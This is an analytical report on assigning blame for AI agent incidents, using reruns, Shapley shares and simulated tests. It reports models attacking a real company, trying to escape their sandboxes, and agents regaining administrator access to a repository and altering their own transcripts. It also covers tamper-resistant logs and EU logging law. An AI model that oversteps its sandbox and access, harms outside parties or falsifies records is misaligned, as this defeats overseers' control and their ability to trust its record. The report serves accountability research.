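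Whether an agent could quit its task also mattered. The internal research model turned to other systems after its assigned target shut down. When the researchers reran it from that point with a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it used the command every time. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but another configuration error prevented it. As with ExploitGym, an agent that could neither finish its task nor quit looked elsewhere.

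### Dividing an incident between prompt, configuration and model

These results allow a rough calculation for the Opus 4.7 incident, though Anthropic did not make one. At the step where the model first found the real company's website, it went ahead in about 83% of one-step reruns. In the same position, a newer model, Mythos 5.1, went ahead in about 18%. In a separate set of reruns, the operator's note stopped Opus 4.7 completely. Without the open connection, no model could have reached the company.

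Suppose the note would have stopped Mythos 5.1 too. The Shapley value then gives about 0.31 to the open connection, 0.31 to the missing note and 0.22 to the choice of model. The model's share is the smallest because replacing it would still have left an 18% chance that the attack went ahead, while correcting either of the other two would have prevented it. If the replacement were Opus 5, which went ahead about half the time, the model's share would fall to about 0.1. The model's share therefore depends on which replacement Anthropic chooses for the comparison.

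Such shares should also be treated with caution because the reruns used fresh random draws, so they measure how the models tend to behave rather than what would have happened in the recorded run. The newer models were also continuing another model's work, and might have behaved differently if they had done the task from the start. Opus 5 almost never held back when continuing the internal research model's run, but held back every time when continuing the run by Mythos 5.

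The researchers built simulated versions of the incidents to compare models from the start of a task. An automated tester tried to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates of that behaviour are probably higher than in ordinary use.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action | Tried to leave its sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
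| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The first column comes from flag-finding tasks with no permitted solution, and the second from software tasks that no model could complete inside its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in. The same situation led to severe harm in 12% of runs with one model and 82% with another, so the model clearly matters. In every run with severe harm, however, the model had correctly described at least part of its surroundings as fake.

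The researchers also staged a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of these eight models carried it out, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that the researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in task scoring did so in 38% of runs. This makes training a plausible cause of such attacks but doesn't establish what caused the behaviour of OpenAI's model.

For Mythos 5, part of the cause was a decision made by people at Anthropic. The company had trained two versions of the model, one with exercises that reward it for accepting that a task is impossible, and one without. It released the version without them because staff found it more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake that probably made the model's behaviour worse. Its tests at the time had shown only a small difference between the two versions, so what it should have expected is debatable.

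### What did the model believe?

The degree of blame depends on what an agent believed, but the agent's reasoning may not reliably show this. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept calling the real internet a simulation in their reasoning. Anthropic later regretted making such strong claims based on what a model had said it believed.

Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence by itself, classified 79% of the evidence as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's output clearly stated this for about 1%. The model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked normally and 27% of the time when told that its answer was a private note.

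Chockler and Halpern's formula could use any of three sets of beliefs, and the beliefs an agent should have had are the easiest to defend here. Investigators can run copies of the model on the same evidence to test what it could have concluded, without having to decide whether its stated belief was sincere.

### What a record must contain

The two investigations show which parts of a record matter for each question. The table's last column describes what the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had.

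| Part of the record | What it helps to decide | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Whose action it was | Investigators could trace almost any message on the board to its author |
| Order | Whether one action preempted another | Transcripts had start and end times, but no times for single actions |
| Inputs | What an agent knew or should have known | Mostly available, though many transcripts had small gaps |
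| Random draws | What this run would have done after a change | No reruns, because the main model was unavailable |
| Effects | Which actions changed anything | Partly from Hugging Face's and OpenAI's own accounts |
| Omissions | Who failed to act | No agent alerted a human; safeguards were outside the investigation |

Investigators can sometimes recover the order of events later. Wijk and colleagues estimated the times of individual actions and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. If nobody saved the random draws, investigators can only estimate them. Mahale distinguishes records that let someone reconstruct a run from those that let someone replay it with one step changed. Most monitoring tools already produce the first kind, but attribution requires the second. Under Mahale's specification, each step also identifies the earlier step whose output it used, because the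 order of two steps doesn't show that one relied on the other.

Omissions, unlike actions, leave no entry in the record. Only a handful of the agents in the Hugging Face case considered alerting a human. An investigator can count not alerting a human as a failure only by comparing the record with a list of duties written before the run.

The length of the transcripts was also a problem, because even a complete record is of limited use if nobody can read it reliably. Most were so long that the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. These agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and they made mistakes that the investigators sometimes didn't notice for a while.

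### Forged, deleted and missing evidence

A record also has to be protected from alteration or deletion by the people and agents it might incriminate. Wijk and colleagues examined agent transcripts and found that the agents had altered parts of about 7% of them.

Du and Chen designed Audita to withstand tampering. Each participant signs its messages with a private key, and the system seals the messages at intervals so that later changes are detectable. When Du and Chen added forged messages to the simulated records, the forgeries failed the signature check and the verdicts stayed the same. On a copy of the records without signatures or seals, the forgeries caused an innocent participant to be blamed in all 450 tests.

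Deletion is harder to deal with because a signature can't restore a missing message. Audita works out every way of filling the gap that fits the remaining evidence and reports the range of possible degrees of responsibility. Suppose executor 1 deleted the customer table and someone has erased the evidence of whether executor 2 did the same at that moment. Executor 1's degree of responsibility is 1 if it acted alone and 1/2 if both calls took effect, so Audita would report a range of 1/2 to 1. In 450 tests with deletions, the range always contained the true value, and the system flagged every missing message and identified its author. Someone who destroys evidence can therefore make the verdict less precise but can't be fully cleared by doing so.

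Investigators can't trace influence that was never recorded. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination between participants to other channels, Audita missed 15.7% of the responsibility on average, though it didn't shift any of it onto the wrong participants. The agents in the Hugging Face case also used several channels. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the repository, and some agents also exchanged files elsewhere.

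The most difficult attacker is an insider that signs its messages honestly but makes an innocent participant a true cause of the harm. The insider can make the harm depend on a message from this victim, as in the example from the start, or arrange events so that only the victim could have prevented a harm that was otherwise certain. Du and Chen tried both methods in 600 simulated incidents. The victim became a full cause every time, with a degree of responsibility of 1, but Audita never found it culpable because it had broken no duty. Audita also identified the insider every time, by checking whose departure from the agreed rules had made the victim decisive.

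A method that reports only causes would have named the victim in all 600 incidents. But Audita's protection depends on the quality of the list of duties. With a vague duty, such as "prevent data loss", the insider could make the victim count as a culprit as well as a cause.

Audita's guarantees also hold only if nobody steals a signing key. Agents that can break into the systems around them might steal one. In the Hugging Face case, the agents had regained administrator access to the repository by 13 July, a week before OpenAI copied the messages for investigators. Wijk and colleagues think the agents are unlikely to have altered the messages in any important way, but can't rule it out. Companies would need to keep both the keys and the sealed record on systems that the agents can't reach.

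### A right to an explanation without a duty to keep logs

European law now gives some people a right to ask what an AI system did, but it doesn't yet require the records needed to establish what caused an outcome. Under the EU's AI Act, whose timetable Mahale sets out, a person affected by certain high-risk decisions, such as a refusal of credit, has had a right since 2 August 2026 to an explanation from the organisation that used the system. The duty to build such systems so that they log events was due to take effect on the same day, but in July 2026 the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

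If a bank's AI agents refuse someone a loan, the applicant can ask the bank what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The bank doesn't have to say which retrieval or tool call was decisive, and it may be unable to if the company that built the pipeline kept no suitable record.

Even the postponed duty might not close the gap, because the Act sets no minimum content for logs of credit decisions. The EU has asked standards bodies to specify how systems should keep records, but only asked them to cover what the Act already mentions. A draft standard on logging could still fill the gap. Companies must keep technical documentation for ten years but logs for only six months, so the logs of what a pipeline did could be deleted years before the description of how it was supposed to work.

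A provision already in force comes closer to what an investigator needs. After reporting a serious incident, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate it, and must inform the authorities before making any change to the system that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects the possibility of a replay, but the provision does not specify what record the investigation should use.

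### Could OpenAI have foreseen the attack?

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence over the attack, it would have to show, among other things, that inadequate safeguards caused the harm and that the harm was foreseeable.

The but-for part of such a claim looks strong, given what the agents did with the shared repository. Foreseeability is less clear. Hugging Face could point out that agents had already gained administrator access and caused an outage before OpenAI restarted the tests. OpenAI could reply that it had investigated and replaced the repository, and that an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents on another company was a different kind of event from an outage. OpenAI's records from 4 to 7 July, between the outage and the restart, would show what its staff expected, which the agents' transcripts can't.
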